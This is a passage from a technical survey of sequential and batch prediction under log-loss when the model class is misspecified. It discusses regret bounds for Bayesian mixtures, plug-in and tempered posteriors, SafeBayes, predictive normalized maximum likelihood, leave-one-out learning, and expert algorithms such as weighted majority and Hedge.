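Vituri and Feder also present a case in between, where the source is either one of the Gaussian models or a Poisson distribution with rate at least $\lambda_0$. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its rate, so for $\lambda_0\le1$ the formula gives $\Gamma_n-\lambda_0/2$. They state that the Jeffreys prior is the best choice in general, but it isn't in this example. A Poisson source with a small variance also has a small mean, so the forecaster needs extra protection only where the mean is small. If the means range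 from 0 to 4 and $\lambda_0=0.1$, the Jeffreys prior, which is uniform here, has a regret 0.45 nats above $C_n$ in the long run. A prior with density proportional to $e^{-\lambda/2}$ between 0.1 and 1, and to $e^{-1/2}$ elsewhere, reduces the excess to about 0.06 nats. The Jeffreys prior is the best choice when the worst source is equally bad at every parameter value, as it is when every variance is possible at every mean.

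### Sources with memory

The same reasoning applies to dependent data if $K$ is replaced by the variance of the summed gradients divided by $n$. Take the class of all coins and a source that starts with a fair toss and then switches sides with probability $f$ on every later toss. The projection is the fair coin for any $f$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the ratio $K/J$ is $(1-f)/f$. The Jeffreys mixture's regret is therefore about

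$$\Gamma_n-\frac{1-f}{2f}\ \text{nats}.$$

At $f=1/2$ the tosses are independent and the regret is $C_n$, or 4.6 bits for a thousand tosses. At $f=0.9$ it is 5.2 bits. As $f$ approaches 1, the tosses almost always alternate, so the number of heads barely varies and the fair coin is also the best fit in hindsight. The regret then approaches $\Gamma_n$, or 5.3 bits.

If the source tends to repeat itself, the number of heads varies widely. At $f=0.1$ the regret is about $-1.2$ bits, because the mixture adapts to whichever side dominates and the fair coin cannot. Vituri and Feder extend the upper limit to Markov models with memory $k$ and sources with longer memory, using an earlier formula by Atteson. The excess over $C_n$ is at most half a nat per parameter.

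This limit applies only to regret, and the mixture of coins still forecasts the alternating tosses badly. Giving 1 percent of the weight to a mixture of Markov models with memory 1 would cut the loss over a thousand of these tosses from about 1,005 bits to under 19, and would add at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any other sequence.

### When the projection is on the edge

Vituri and Feder's theorem assumes that the projection lies in the interior of the class. Suppose the models are coins with bias between 0.4 and 0.6 and the true bias is 0.8. The projection is then the coin with bias 0.6, at the edge of the class, and the likelihood falls steeply as the bias moves away from it. Only models within a distance of order $1/n$ do nearly as well as the projection, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ when the projection is in the interior. The prior weight on useful models is therefore smaller by a factor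 of order $\sqrt n$, and the Jeffreys mixture's regret grows like $\log n$ instead of $\frac12\log n$. The regret is 7.4 bits at a thousand tosses and 17.3 bits at a million, where $\Gamma_n$ is only 7.3 bits.

Giving 2 percent of the prior weight to each of the two edge coins solves this. The regret for any true bias outside the interval is then at most $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits, however many tosses there are. For a bias inside the interval, the change adds at most 0.06 bits of regret. At a million tosses $C_n$ is 6.6 bits, so sources well outside the class no longer determine the worst case.

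Vituri and Feder numerically calculated the confined regret for model coins with bias between 0.25 and 0.75 and a source of any bias. They found it to be 0.3 bits above $C_n$ and describe this excess as constant. But the excess should eventually vanish for the best mixture, because the weights on the edge coins can shrink slowly as the sequence grows.

### Forecasting with one fitted model

Many forecasters skip the averaging, fit a single model to the data so far, and use it for the next outcome. Coding theorists call this a *plug-in* predictor. As the previous section mentioned, Grünwald and De Rooij found in 2005 that its regret for a one-parameter exponential family, parametrized by the mean, is

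$$\frac c2\log n+O(1),\qquad c=\frac{\text{variance of the source}}{\text{variance of the projection}}.$$

An error of $\Delta$ in the estimated mean adds about $\Delta^2/(2v)$ nats to the expected loss, where $v$ is the projection's variance. After $t$ outcomes, $\Delta^2$ averages the source's variance divided by $t$, so the extra loss per outcome is about $c/(2t)$, where $c$ is the source's variance divided by $v$.

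The ratio $c$ has no upper limit. A Poisson model with mean 10 has variance 10, but counts from a geometric distribution with the same mean have variance 110, so $c=11$. Over a thousand outcomes the leading term is 38 nats, compared with 3.5 for a mixture. In these families $c$ equals $KJ^{-1}$, which lowers a mixture's regret by $c/2$ nats.

Grünwald and De Rooij studied the best-fitting model and close variants of it. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) prove in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* that choosing the model by some other rule doesn't help either. If the source belongs to a second exponential family with the same means and $c$ times the variance, any sequence of estimates can also be used to forecast within that family, where the model is correct. By a theorem of Rissanen's, the regret in the second family is at least about $\frac12\log n$ for almost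 every true mean. The same errors in the mean add $c$ times as much loss in the original family, so the regret in the original family is at least about $\frac c2\log n$.

Coins are the exception, because every i.i.d. source of heads and tails is itself a coin.

Grünwald and Kotłowski also give an inexpensive repair. They multiply the fitted model's probability for an outcome $x$ by

$$\frac{1+(x-\hat\mu)^2/(2tv)}{1+1/(2t)},$$

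where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean and $v$ the fitted model's variance. This moves a little probability from the centre to the tails. The denominator adds about $\frac12\log n$ to the total loss. The numerator saves about $\frac c2\log n$ on average, which cancels the plug-in predictor's regret and leaves $\frac12\log n$, as for a mixture. For some standard families the proof requires only that the source's fourth moment be finite.

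### Good log-loss from bad models

Log-loss guarantees apply to the mixture's forecasts. People also use the posterior to choose a model, or to find one that predicts well by another measure, and this can be much harder when every model is wrong. Suppose the models are coins with bias 0.2 and 0.8 and the true bias is 0.6. The 0.8 coin is only slightly better, and after 50 tosses the 0.2 coin fits the data at least as well about one time in ten. With twenty such inferior models whose results were independent, at least one would fit as well as the better model or beat it about 88 percent of the time.

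Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* uses an infinite model class in its proof. Grünwald and van Ommen later explained that this class contains so many bad models that some are always ahead by chance, so the posterior puts most of its weight on a bad model at every sample size, although the particular bad model keeps changing.

The classification example is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same effect in ordinary linear regression. Their models predict a number $Y$ from the first $p$ of 50 input variables, with Gaussian noise of constant variance. The prior covers every $p$ from 0 to 50 and gives small models more weight. In the data, half the points are "easy", with all inputs and $Y$ exactly zero. In the other half, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and $Y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first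 four, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/20. The models are wrong only in assuming constant noise variance. The best model uses the first four inputs with the correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40.

Averaged over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 data points, the squared error of its predictions was about three times that of the best model. It recovered with more data, but much more slowly when there were 100 input variables. In a control experiment without easy points, where the model was correct, Bayesian prediction did well with either number of variables. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that with infinitely many variables the posterior might never recover, which the experiments suggest but don't prove. They call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often anything similar happens in real data. The effect was weaker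 when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

During the same period the mixture's regret was strongly negative. At about 90 data points, its log-loss was more than 30 nats lower than the best single model's. If the model and prior were right, the chance of a lead of $K$ nats or more would be at most $e^{-K}$, by the Markov's inequality argument used earlier for rival strategies. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead *hypercompression* and treat it as evidence that the model or the prior is wrong.

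For any single model with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and expected squared error $S$, the expected log-loss is

$$\frac{S}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

A model with nearly the best log-loss must therefore have nearly the best squared error. The formula doesn't apply to an average of models, because the average's variance can change with the inputs. When all inputs are zero, the coefficients have no effect and the models predict the same mean, so the averaged forecast is narrow. The overfitted models' small noise variances make it narrower still. At other inputs, the models' different coefficients give different means, so the averaged forecast is wider.

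For example, suppose the forecast has a variance of 1/400 at the easy points and 1/40 at the others, where errors in its mean double the squared error. Compared with the best model, its log-loss is $\frac12\log10=1.15$ nats lower at each easy point and 1 nat higher at each of the others. Its average log-loss is 0.08 nats lower, although its squared error is twice as large.

The mixture can beat the best model in this way only if some average of the models is closer to the source than any single model is. That is impossible if the class already contains every average of its members. The class of Gaussian regression models with a constant noise variance is far from containing all such averages.

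### Tempered posteriors

A widely studied remedy is to weaken the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

$$w_\eta(\theta\mid y^n)\ \propto\ w(\theta)\,P_\theta(y^n)^{\eta}.$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ gives a *tempered*, or fractional, posterior. It equals the ordinary posterior when $\eta=1$ and the prior when $\eta=0$. When $\eta=1/4$, a hundred outcomes count as much as twenty-five. This gives the posterior the correct width when the models are Gaussian with variance 1 and the source has variance 4.

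The learning rate has to be chosen from the data, and the usual Bayesian method of picking the value with the smallest total log-loss fails. In the regression experiments it gave values close to 1, because the averaged forecast already had a very low log-loss. Grünwald and van Ommen's *SafeBayes* algorithm instead goes through the data in order for each candidate $\eta$, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and records the average of the models' separate losses on the next point. It picks the $\eta$ with the smallest total.

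The models' average loss is never below the loss of their averaged forecast, and the gap is large when the models disagree. For the coins with bias 0.2 and 0.8 at equal weights, the averaged forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit, while the models lose 1.32 bits on average. The score therefore favours learning rates at which the posterior concentrates on models that predict well individually.

In the regression experiments, SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1. It needed about twice as many data points as in the correct-model experiment to reach a given squared error, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry little information. An earlier theorem of Grünwald's guarantees that SafeBayes finds the best model, but only if the ratios between the models' densities are bounded, which they aren't for Gaussian models. The theorem also applies to an average of the successive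 posteriors.

Tempering isn't a safer choice for log-loss. For Gaussian models with unit variance and an initially uniform prior, the tempered posterior after $t$ outcomes has variance $1/(\eta t)$, so the averaged forecast has variance $1+1/(\eta t)$. Repeating the calculation of the previous section gives a regret of

$$\Big(V+\frac{1-V}{\eta}\Big)\,\frac12\log n$$

to leading order, for a source of variance $V$. The factor in brackets takes these values:

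| Learning rate | $V=0$ | $V=1$ | $V=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| plug-in ($\eta\to\infty$) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A low learning rate helps if the data are more spread out than the models allow, and hurts if they are less spread out. Only $\eta=1$ keeps the regret at $\frac12\log n$ whatever the variance of the data, so it is the best choice for a forecaster who wants protection against any variance. Grünwald and van Ommen likewise recommend ordinary Bayesian prediction to anyone who cares only about log-loss.

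Several methods set the learning rate so that posterior intervals have the correct coverage. Jewson points out that a single rate generally can't do this for all parameters. If a source has variance 4 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the models assume 1 in both, then $\eta=1/4$ corrects the first interval but makes the second twice as wide as it should be. Jewson describes two alternatives, by Giummolè and colleagues in 2019 and Frazier and colleagues in 2023, that change the shape of the log-likelihood so that the posterior has the sandwich covariance in every direction.

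Tempering can also follow from weaker assumptions about the data. Jewson reports a 2025 result by Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson for linear regression. If one specifies only the mean and variance of the outcomes, the usual substitute for the likelihood gives a tempered posterior. For models with unit variance and data with variance $V$, the log-loss $\frac12(y-\mu)^2$ becomes $\frac1{2V}(y-\mu)^2$, which is the same as setting $\eta=1/V$.

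Changing the learning rate does not change the target, which is still the KL projection. For Gaussian models the projection has the same mean as the source, so if one outcome in a hundred is a faulty reading of 100 and the rest average zero, the posterior concentrates near a mean of 1. If the faulty readings should have little influence, a different loss is needed. A *Gibbs posterior* replaces the log-loss in Bayes' rule with a loss chosen for the task, such as one that grows only linearly for large errors. Jewson lists many such proposals, including a 2025 paper by Marusic and colleagues on Bayesian versions of robust estimators. Gibbs posteriors also need a learning rate, because multiplying a loss by ten does not move its minimum but makes the posterior much narrower.

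## What changes when the learner predicts once, after a batch of data?

The guarantees so far apply to the loss summed over a whole sequence. In much of statistics and machine learning, a learner instead receives $n$ outcomes as training data and forecasts only outcome $n+1$. The *batch regret* is the learner's expected loss on that outcome minus that of the KL projection.

A small total regret doesn't guarantee a small batch regret. Suppose a forecaster uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule for 999 tosses of a fair coin and then, on the thousandth, forecasts heads with probability 0.01. The total regret rises from 4.6 bits to 6.9, which is still small for a thousand tosses. But the regret on the last toss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.0007 if the forecaster had kept using the rule.

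The batch regret can also be small when the total regret is large or infinite. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* gives examples with coins where the error on the next toss is always small although the cumulative error may be large. For Gaussian models whose mean can be any real number, no strategy has a finite worst-case total regret. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) explains that this is because the learner makes the first forecast before any data arrive. A single training outcome is enough to make the batch regret finite.

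Vituri and Feder connect the two problems by letting the learner predict $l$ outcomes after $n$ training outcomes. For an alphabet with $d$ free probabilities, the total regret over the $l$ outcomes is about $\frac d2\log(1+l/n)$ nats when both numbers are large. For a coin, the total regret is 4.6 bits over the first thousand tosses and only half a bit over the next thousand.

### Averaging an online predictor's forecasts

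*Online-to-batch conversion* turns a bound on the total regret into a bound on the batch regret. Let $q_t$ be the online predictor's forecast after $t$ outcomes. The learner keeps all of these forecasts and uses their average for the next outcome:

$$\bar q=\frac1{n+1}\sum_{t=0}^n q_t.$$

Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of an average forecast is at most the average of the separate losses. If the outcomes are independent draws from one source, $q_t$ has the same expected loss on outcome $n+1$ as on outcome $t+1$, for which the online predictor made it. Therefore

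$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\bar q(Y_{n+1})\big]\ \le\ \frac1{n+1}\sum_{t=0}^n\mathbb E\big[-\log q_t(Y_{t+1})\big].$$

Subtracting the projection's expected loss from both sides shows that the batch regret is at most the total regret over $n+1$ outcomes, divided by $n+1$. This holds even if the source is not in the model class. Yang and Barron's density estimate is an average of this kind.

For a coin, a total regret of 4.6 bits over a thousand tosses gives a batch regret of at most 0.0046 bits. This bound is about six times too large, since a good online predictor's last forecast has a regret of about $1/(2n)$ nats, or 0.0007 bits. The bound is loose because it averages over all the forecasts, including early ones based on very little data. The regret of forecast $t$ is about $d/(2t)$, and averaging this over $t$ gives $\frac{d}{2n}\log n$ instead of $\frac{d}{2n}$. The gap is smaller for richer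 classes. If the total regret grows like $n^{1/3}$, as for the densities with bounded slope, the regret of forecast $t$ falls like $t^{-2/3}$, and the average is only about three times the regret of the last forecast.

If the learner uses only the last forecast, a bound on the total regret gives little information about that forecast's regret. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2011), in *Bounds on Individual Risk for Log-loss Predictors*, posed the open problem of deriving bounds at a fixed sample size from cumulative ones. Forster and Warmuth (2000), in *Relative Expected Instantaneous Loss Bounds*, had already used direct arguments to obtain bounds of order $1/n$ for density estimation and linear regression, where the standard conversion gives $(\log n)/n$.

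All of these bounds are averages over training sets. Against a wrong model class, the regret can be negative on some training sets, which can hide large positive values on others. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) gives a bound for averaged forecasts that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It requires changing the loss used to update the weights, so that each model's forecast is blended equally with the current mixture's. For $N$ equally weighted models whose losses stay within one nat of the mixture's, the bound is

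$$\frac{2\log N+8\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

plus a small smoothing term. With sixteen models, a thousand outcomes and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.03 nats, compared with 0.003 for the bound on the average.

### When the source is in the class

Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, restate a result from their 2018 work, which is the batch version of the redundancy-capacity theorem. The smallest worst-case batch regret is

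$$\max_w I_w(\theta;Y_{n+1}\mid Y^n),$$

the largest *conditional mutual information* between the parameter and the next outcome. This measures what the next outcome reveals about $\theta$ to someone who has already seen the training data. Summing it over successive outcomes, with the prior fixed, gives the mutual information of the online theorem. An online forecaster's prior has to serve for every outcome, while the batch prior can be chosen for one. When the models treat outcomes as independent, each outcome reveals no more than the one before, so the batch regret is at most $C_{n+1}/(n+1)$, in agreement with the averaging argument.

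For an alphabet of $m$ letters the value is $(m-1)/(2n)$ to first order. The rules that come close to it differ from the online ones. An *add-$\beta$ rule* forecasts heads with probability $(k+\beta)/(n+2\beta)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, so that $\beta=\frac12$ is the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule and $\beta=1$ is Laplace's. Fogel and Feder collect the known batch results:

- The best rule with a fixed $\beta$ has a regret of $0.509(m-1)/n$, slightly above the optimum.
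- A rule with $\beta=\frac34$ reaches $(m-1)/(2n)$ if it is adjusted near the edges.
- If the edges are ignored, the best constant is $1+\sqrt{1/6}\approx1.41$.

These constants all come from outcomes that are rare in the training data. Suppose a coin seldom lands heads, and the training data contain $\lambda$ heads on average. Approximating the number of heads by a Poisson distribution gives the add-$\beta$ rule a regret of about

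$$\frac1n\left[\frac12+\frac1\lambda\Big(\frac{\beta^2}2-\beta+\frac5{12}\Big)\right]$$

when $\lambda$ is moderately large, and $\beta/n$ when $\lambda=0$. At $\beta=\frac12$ the inner bracket is $1/24$, so the regret is a little too high; at $\lambda=4$ it is $0.508/n$. The bracket is zero at $1\pm\sqrt{1/6}$ and negative in between. With $\beta=\frac34$ the regret therefore stays below $1/(2n)$ for coins that show a moderate number of heads, but it is $0.75/n$ for a coin that never lands heads, which is why that rule needs the adjustment.

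The right amount of smoothing also depends on the model class. Vituri and Feder computed the best forecasts after 99 tosses with no heads. If the class contains all coins, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 percent. If the class contains only coins with bias between 0.01 and 0.99, it is 1.4 percent when the source is in the class and 1.2 percent when the source can be any coin.

### When the source is outside the class

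For misspecified data, Vituri and Feder derive a regret formula similar to the online one. The regret is the maximum, over priors on the sources, of the conditional mutual information minus the average divergence from the class, now measured on one outcome. They also prove a batch version of the shell theorem, which shows that the regret lies between the realizable regret of the class and that of a slightly enlarged class, up to an error that tends to zero.

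That error term is a weakness in the batch version. In the online problem the regret grows, so an error that tends to zero is negligible. The batch regret tends to zero, at the rate $1/n$, and the error in the theorem can be much larger. With the shell that Vituri and Feder use in their numerical example for $n=1000$, the proof allows an error of 0.75 nats, while the regret is about 0.0005 nats. So their numerical results are better evidence that the regrets are close than the theorem is.

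They computed the regret for model coins with bias between 0.25 and 0.75. The entries below are in units of $1/(2n)$ nats, where $n$ includes the predicted toss:

| $n$ | Source in the class | Any coin as source | Source in a slightly enlarged class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8710 | 0.8728 | 0.9171 |
| 1000 | 0.9798 | 0.9816 | 0.9837 |

At $n=1000$ the enlarged class covers biases from about 0.223 to 0.777. Misspecification adds only 0.2 percent to the regret. The relative gap is about the same at both lengths, so the table doesn't show it vanishing. The values are below 1 because knowing that the best model lies in a limited range helps the learner, especially with few tosses.

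For Gaussian models with known variance and a mean anywhere in $d$ dimensions, Mourtada and Gaïffas find that the worst-case batch regret over all sources with finite variance is exactly

$$\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac1n\Big).$$

The learner forecasts with the Bayesian mixture under a flat prior. In one dimension, for Gaussian models with variance 1, this mixture is a Gaussian centred on the mean of the $n$ training points, with variance $1+1/n$. As in the online problem, the source's variance $V$ cancels, which leaves a regret of $\frac12\log(1+1/n)$. This equals the realizable value, so misspecification does not increase the regret at any sample size.

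In online prediction, the total regret still depended on $V$ through a constant, $-V/2$. When the range of means is wide, that constant comes entirely from the first outcome. The mixture's first forecast is nearly flat, so its loss hardly depends on the source's spread, whereas the projection's loss does. A batch learner does not have to predict the first outcome.

A learner who must choose a single model can't match this. The fitted Gaussian has a regret of $V/(2n)$, and Mourtada and Gaïffas show that no other way of choosing the mean has a lower worst-case regret. For $V=4$ and $n=1000$, the fitted Gaussian's regret is 0.002 nats, compared with 0.0005 for the learner without this restriction.

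### Refitting with the outcome included

Mourtada and Gaïffas also give a construction that works for any class, the *Sample Minmax Predictor*. Suppose we fit the best model to all $n+1$ outcomes, including the one to be predicted. The fitted model's average loss on them is at most the projection's. Since the outcomes are independent draws, its expected loss is the same on each, so its expected loss on outcome $n+1$ is also at most the projection's. A learner whose loss on that outcome is close to the fitted model's therefore has small regret.

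The learner doesn't know the outcome, but can refit the model for every possible value of it. Let $\hat\theta_y$ be the best fit to the training data with $y$ added. The forecast is

$$q(y)=\frac{P_{\hat\theta_y}(y)}{\sum_{y'}P_{\hat\theta_{y'}}(y')}.$$

The predictive normalized maximum likelihood forecast refits the model with each possible outcome added to the training data, takes the probability the refitted model gives that outcome, and divides by the total over all outcomes. Whatever the outcome, the forecast's loss exceeds the refitted model's by the logarithm of this total, and the expected value of that logarithm bounds the batch regret for every i.i.d. source. For $m$ letters and $n$ training samples, the refitted model gives letter $y$ the probability $(k_y+1)/(n+1)$, where $k_y$ is its count in the training data. Normalizing gives Laplace's rule, $(k_y+1)/(n+m)$, and the bound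 is $\log\frac{n+m}{n+1}$, which is at most $(m-1)/n$. For one-dimensional Gaussians with unknown mean and unit variance, the forecast is a Gaussian with variance $(1+1/n)^2$, and the bound is $\log(1+1/n)$, twice the exact optimum.

The method is most useful where choosing a single model works badly, as in logistic regression, which models the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a linear function of $d$ inputs. Suppose the input vectors have length at most $R$ and the coefficient vectors have length at most $B$. Mourtada and Gaïffas cite an earlier result that no rule choosing one model can guarantee a better rate than the smaller of $BR/\sqrt n$ and $de^{BR}/n$. A version of their predictor with a penalty on large coefficients has regret of order $(d+B^2R^2)/n$. With $d=10$, $BR=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the regret is 0.011 for their predictor and at least 0.1 in the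 worst case for any rule that chooses one model. Each forecast requires two fits, one with the new case labelled yes and one with it labelled no.

### When the outcome is arbitrary

If the data don't come from a random source, it isn't clear what a learner's single forecast should be compared with. A comparator chosen to fit only the test outcome is too strong. For a coin flip, it would give the observed outcome probability one, so no learner could guarantee a regret below one bit, however much training data it had. A comparator fitted only to the training data is too weak, because the learner can copy it and have zero regret.

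Earlier, in 2019, Fogel and Feder proposed fitting the comparator to the training data and the test outcome together, and taking the worst case over the test outcome. By Shtarkov's argument, the best strategy normalizes the refitted probabilities, which gives the forecast $q(y)$ above. Fogel and Feder call this forecast *predictive normalized maximum likelihood* (pNML). Mourtada and Gaïffas note that its formula coincides with one variant of *sequential normalized maximum likelihood*, a strategy that had already been introduced for online prediction.

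The regret of pNML is the same for every test outcome, so the learner can compute it before seeing the outcome. For a coin it is $\log\frac{n+2}{n+1}$, whatever the $n$ training outcomes are. For models with inputs, the regret varies with the new input, so it indicates how well the training data determine the forecast for that input.

Fogel and Feder's 2025 paper shows that pNML can fail on a very simple class. Each hypothesis labels every input 0 except for one special input, which it labels 1. Suppose a million different inputs have all had the label 0, and a new input arrives. If its label is 1, the hypothesis with this special input fits all the data perfectly, and if its label is 0, a hypothesis with its special input elsewhere does. Both refitted probabilities are 1, so pNML gives each label probability 1/2, and its regret is one bit however large the training set is. A second version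 of pNML, which scores the comparator on all the data and not only on the test outcome, fails in the same way. Yet *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation* (2011) shows that this version does well as an online strategy for exponential families, where it removes two defects of forecasting with the best-fitting model: suboptimal regret and the need for bounded data.

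### Leaving one outcome out

In the failure just described, the million zeros are strong evidence that the next label is 0, but a worst case over the test outcome ignores them. Fogel and Feder's *leave-one-out* criterion uses that evidence. For an arbitrary sequence of $N$ outcomes, with inputs if there are any, the learner forecasts each outcome from the other $N-1$. The regret is the learner's average loss over the $N$ forecasts minus that of the best single model for the whole sequence. Equivalently, an opponent writes any $N$ outcomes on cards, the cards are shuffled, and the learner sees all but one and forecasts the last.

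For $m$ letters without inputs, Laplace's rule has the same regret on every sequence. Suppose letter $j$ appears $v_j$ times. The best model gives it probability $v_j/N$. When the learner has to forecast a held-out $j$, the remaining data contain it $v_j-1$ times, and Laplace's rule gives it probability $v_j/(N+m-1)$. The ratio of the two is the same for every letter, so the regret is exactly

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{m-1}N\Big).$$

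Fogel and Feder prove that no rule can do better than $(m-1)/N$ to first order, and leave open whether the next term can be improved. A short argument shows that it can't. Suppose the opponent chooses the letter counts uniformly from all possible counts. Given the remaining outcomes, the probability that the held-out letter is $j$ is proportional to one plus the count of $j$ among them. This is Laplace's forecast, so no rule has a lower average loss against this opponent, and none can have a lower worst case.

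The regret is twice the realizable value of $(m-1)/(2N)$, even though the learner's estimates are much more accurate than in the realizable setting. For a sequence with 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best coin has bias 0.6. Holding out a head leaves 599 heads in 999 tosses, a frequency of 0.5996, and holding out a tail leaves a frequency of 0.6006. Both are within 0.001 of the best coin's bias, whereas in the realizable setting the frequency of heads in 1,000 tosses typically differs from the true bias by about 0.015.

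Fogel and Feder explain the doubling by the direction of the errors. Holding out a letter always lowers its frequency in the remaining data, so the learner always underestimates the letter it is about to see. The extra loss is proportional to the error itself:

$$\sum_j\theta_j\cdot\frac{1-\theta_j}{(N-1)\,\theta_j}=\frac{m-1}{N-1},$$

where $\theta_j=v_j/N$. In the realizable setting the errors $\delta_j$ in the estimated probabilities add up to zero, because both the estimates and the true probabilities add up to 1. The terms proportional to the errors cancel, which leaves $\sum_j\delta_j^2/(2\theta_j)$. On average this is $(m-1)/(2N)$.

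The effect of hindsight described in the individual-sequence section gives the same answer. The best fit beats the true model by half a nat per parameter over the whole sequence, or $(m-1)/(2N)$ per outcome. Adding this to the realizable regret doubles it. In online prediction, hindsight hardly matters because it adds only a constant to a regret that grows like $\log n$, but here both terms are of order $1/N$.

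Gaussian models with variance 1 show the effect of the comparator clearly. The table gives the leading terms for forecasts centred on the mean of $n$ training outcomes. $V$ is the variance of the source in the middle column and of the sequence in the last:

| Variance of the forecast | Regret against the KL projection | Leave-one-out regret |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ (fitted model) | $V/2n$ | $V/n$ |
| $1+1/n$ (flat-prior mixture) | $1/2n$ | $(1+V)/2n$ |
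| $(1+1/n)^2$ (pNML) | $(2-V)/2n$ | $1/n$ |

The two columns always differ by $V/2n$, the best fit's advantage over the projection. The mixture has a guarantee for any i.i.d. source, but its leave-one-out regret is unbounded. pNML's leave-one-out regret is the same on every sequence, and its regret against the projection can be up to $1/n$.

### Classes of rules

The criterion also covers classes of rules that assign a yes-or-no label to each input. Each rule gives its label probability 1, so a single mistake means infinite loss, and only sequences that some rule in the class fits perfectly matter. If the VC dimension is $d$, meaning that the rules can label at most $d$ inputs in every possible way, they produce at most $(eN/d)^d$ labelings of $N$ inputs. A learner can fix an order for the inputs and forecast each held-out label from the earlier ones, using a uniform mixture over these labelings.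 Its total loss is at most $d\log(eN/d)$, so its regret is at most about $\frac{d\log N}N$.

Fogel and Feder show that for every $d$, some class requires this rate. For $d=1$, an example is the class on which pNML fails. Suppose the learner gives probability $q$ to the label 1 after seeing only zeros. If all labels are 0, the regret is about $q$. If exactly one label is 1, the regret is $\frac1N\log\frac1q$. For a thousand inputs, these two regrets are equal at about 0.005 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for pNML.

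Other classes of the same dimension are easier. A threshold rule assigns 1 to every input above some threshold and 0 to the rest. When the learner holds out one of the $N$ labels, the others determine it unless its input is next to the threshold. At most two labels are therefore uncertain, and forecasting 1/2 for those gives a regret of at most $2/N$ bits, with no logarithmic factor.

Fogel and Feder extend the $\frac{d\log N}{N}$ rate to classes where each hypothesis sorts the inputs into two groups and gives each group its own outcome probabilities. Their proof weights the possible groupings by past performance, but the past forecasts it uses depend on the held-out outcome, which the learner hasn't seen. Forecasting only from earlier outcomes, with a Krichevsky–Trofimov rule in each group, avoids this problem and gives a regret of about $\frac{(d+1)\log N}{N}$ for yes-or-no outcomes.

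## How far apart are the settings for losses other than log-loss?

Under log-loss, a finite class of $N$ models has regret at most $\log N$, whether the source is in the class or the sequence is arbitrary. Under other losses, the settings can differ much more. If we count wrong guesses, for example, the regret over $n$ rounds rises from order $\log N$ to order $\sqrt{n\log N}$ when no member of the class is perfect.

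### Counting errors

Suppose a forecaster has to guess $n$ yes-or-no outcomes in turn, and before each one sees the guesses of $N$ *experts*, which can be any source of guesses, such as models or people. In the realizable case, at least one expert is never wrong. The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the experts with no errors so far and follows the majority of them. Whenever the majority is wrong, the algorithm removes at least half of the list, so at most $N/2^m$ experts remain after $m$ errors. An expert that is never wrong always remains, so $N/2^m\ge1$ and $m\le\log_2N$. With 100 experts, the forecaster makes at most 6 errors, however many rounds there are.

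If every expert errs sometimes, the list eventually becomes empty. Littlestone and Warmuth's *weighted majority algorithm* instead multiplies an expert's weight by a factor $\beta<1$ after each error, and guesses whichever answer has more weight behind it. The review *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* gives their result: if the best expert errs $L^*$ times, the algorithm errs at most

$$\frac{\ln N+L^*\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}$$

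times. As $\beta$ goes to 0 with $L^*=0$, this becomes $\log_2N$ again. For any other $L^*$, the bound is more than twice the best expert's errors, because $\ln(1/\beta)$ is always more than twice the denominator.

An argument that goes back to Cover shows that no deterministic rule avoids this factor of two. For every such rule, there is a sequence of length $n$ on which all its guesses are wrong. If one expert always answers yes and another always answers no, one of them is right at least half the time, so on that sequence the rule makes $n$ mistakes and the best expert makes at most $n/2$.

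Randomizing the guess removes the factor of two, provided the opponent picks the outcome before the random draw. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, give Vovk's bound for this case, which is exactly half the bound above. With 100 experts and $\beta$ tuned to $L^*$, the expected number of errors is at most 3.3 if some expert is perfect, 124 if the best expert errs 100 times, and 1,070 if it errs 1,000 times. The bound on the regret is about $\sqrt{L^*\ln N}$, so it grows smoothly as the best expert gets worse.

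A bound that doesn't involve $L^*$ comes from the *Hedge* algorithm, which follows expert $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Let $W$ be the average of $e^{-\eta L_i}$ over the experts, which starts at 1. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the forecaster's expected loss in a round is $\hat\ell$, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the round multiplies $W$ by at most $e^{-\eta\hat\ell+\eta^2/8}$. After $n$ rounds, with total expected loss $\hat L$,

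$$\frac1N e^{-\eta L^*}\le W\le e^{-\eta\hat L+n\eta^2/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}8.$$

Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/n}$ gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{n\ln N/2}$. For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 152 errors, compared with 6 for the halving algorithm when one expert is perfect.

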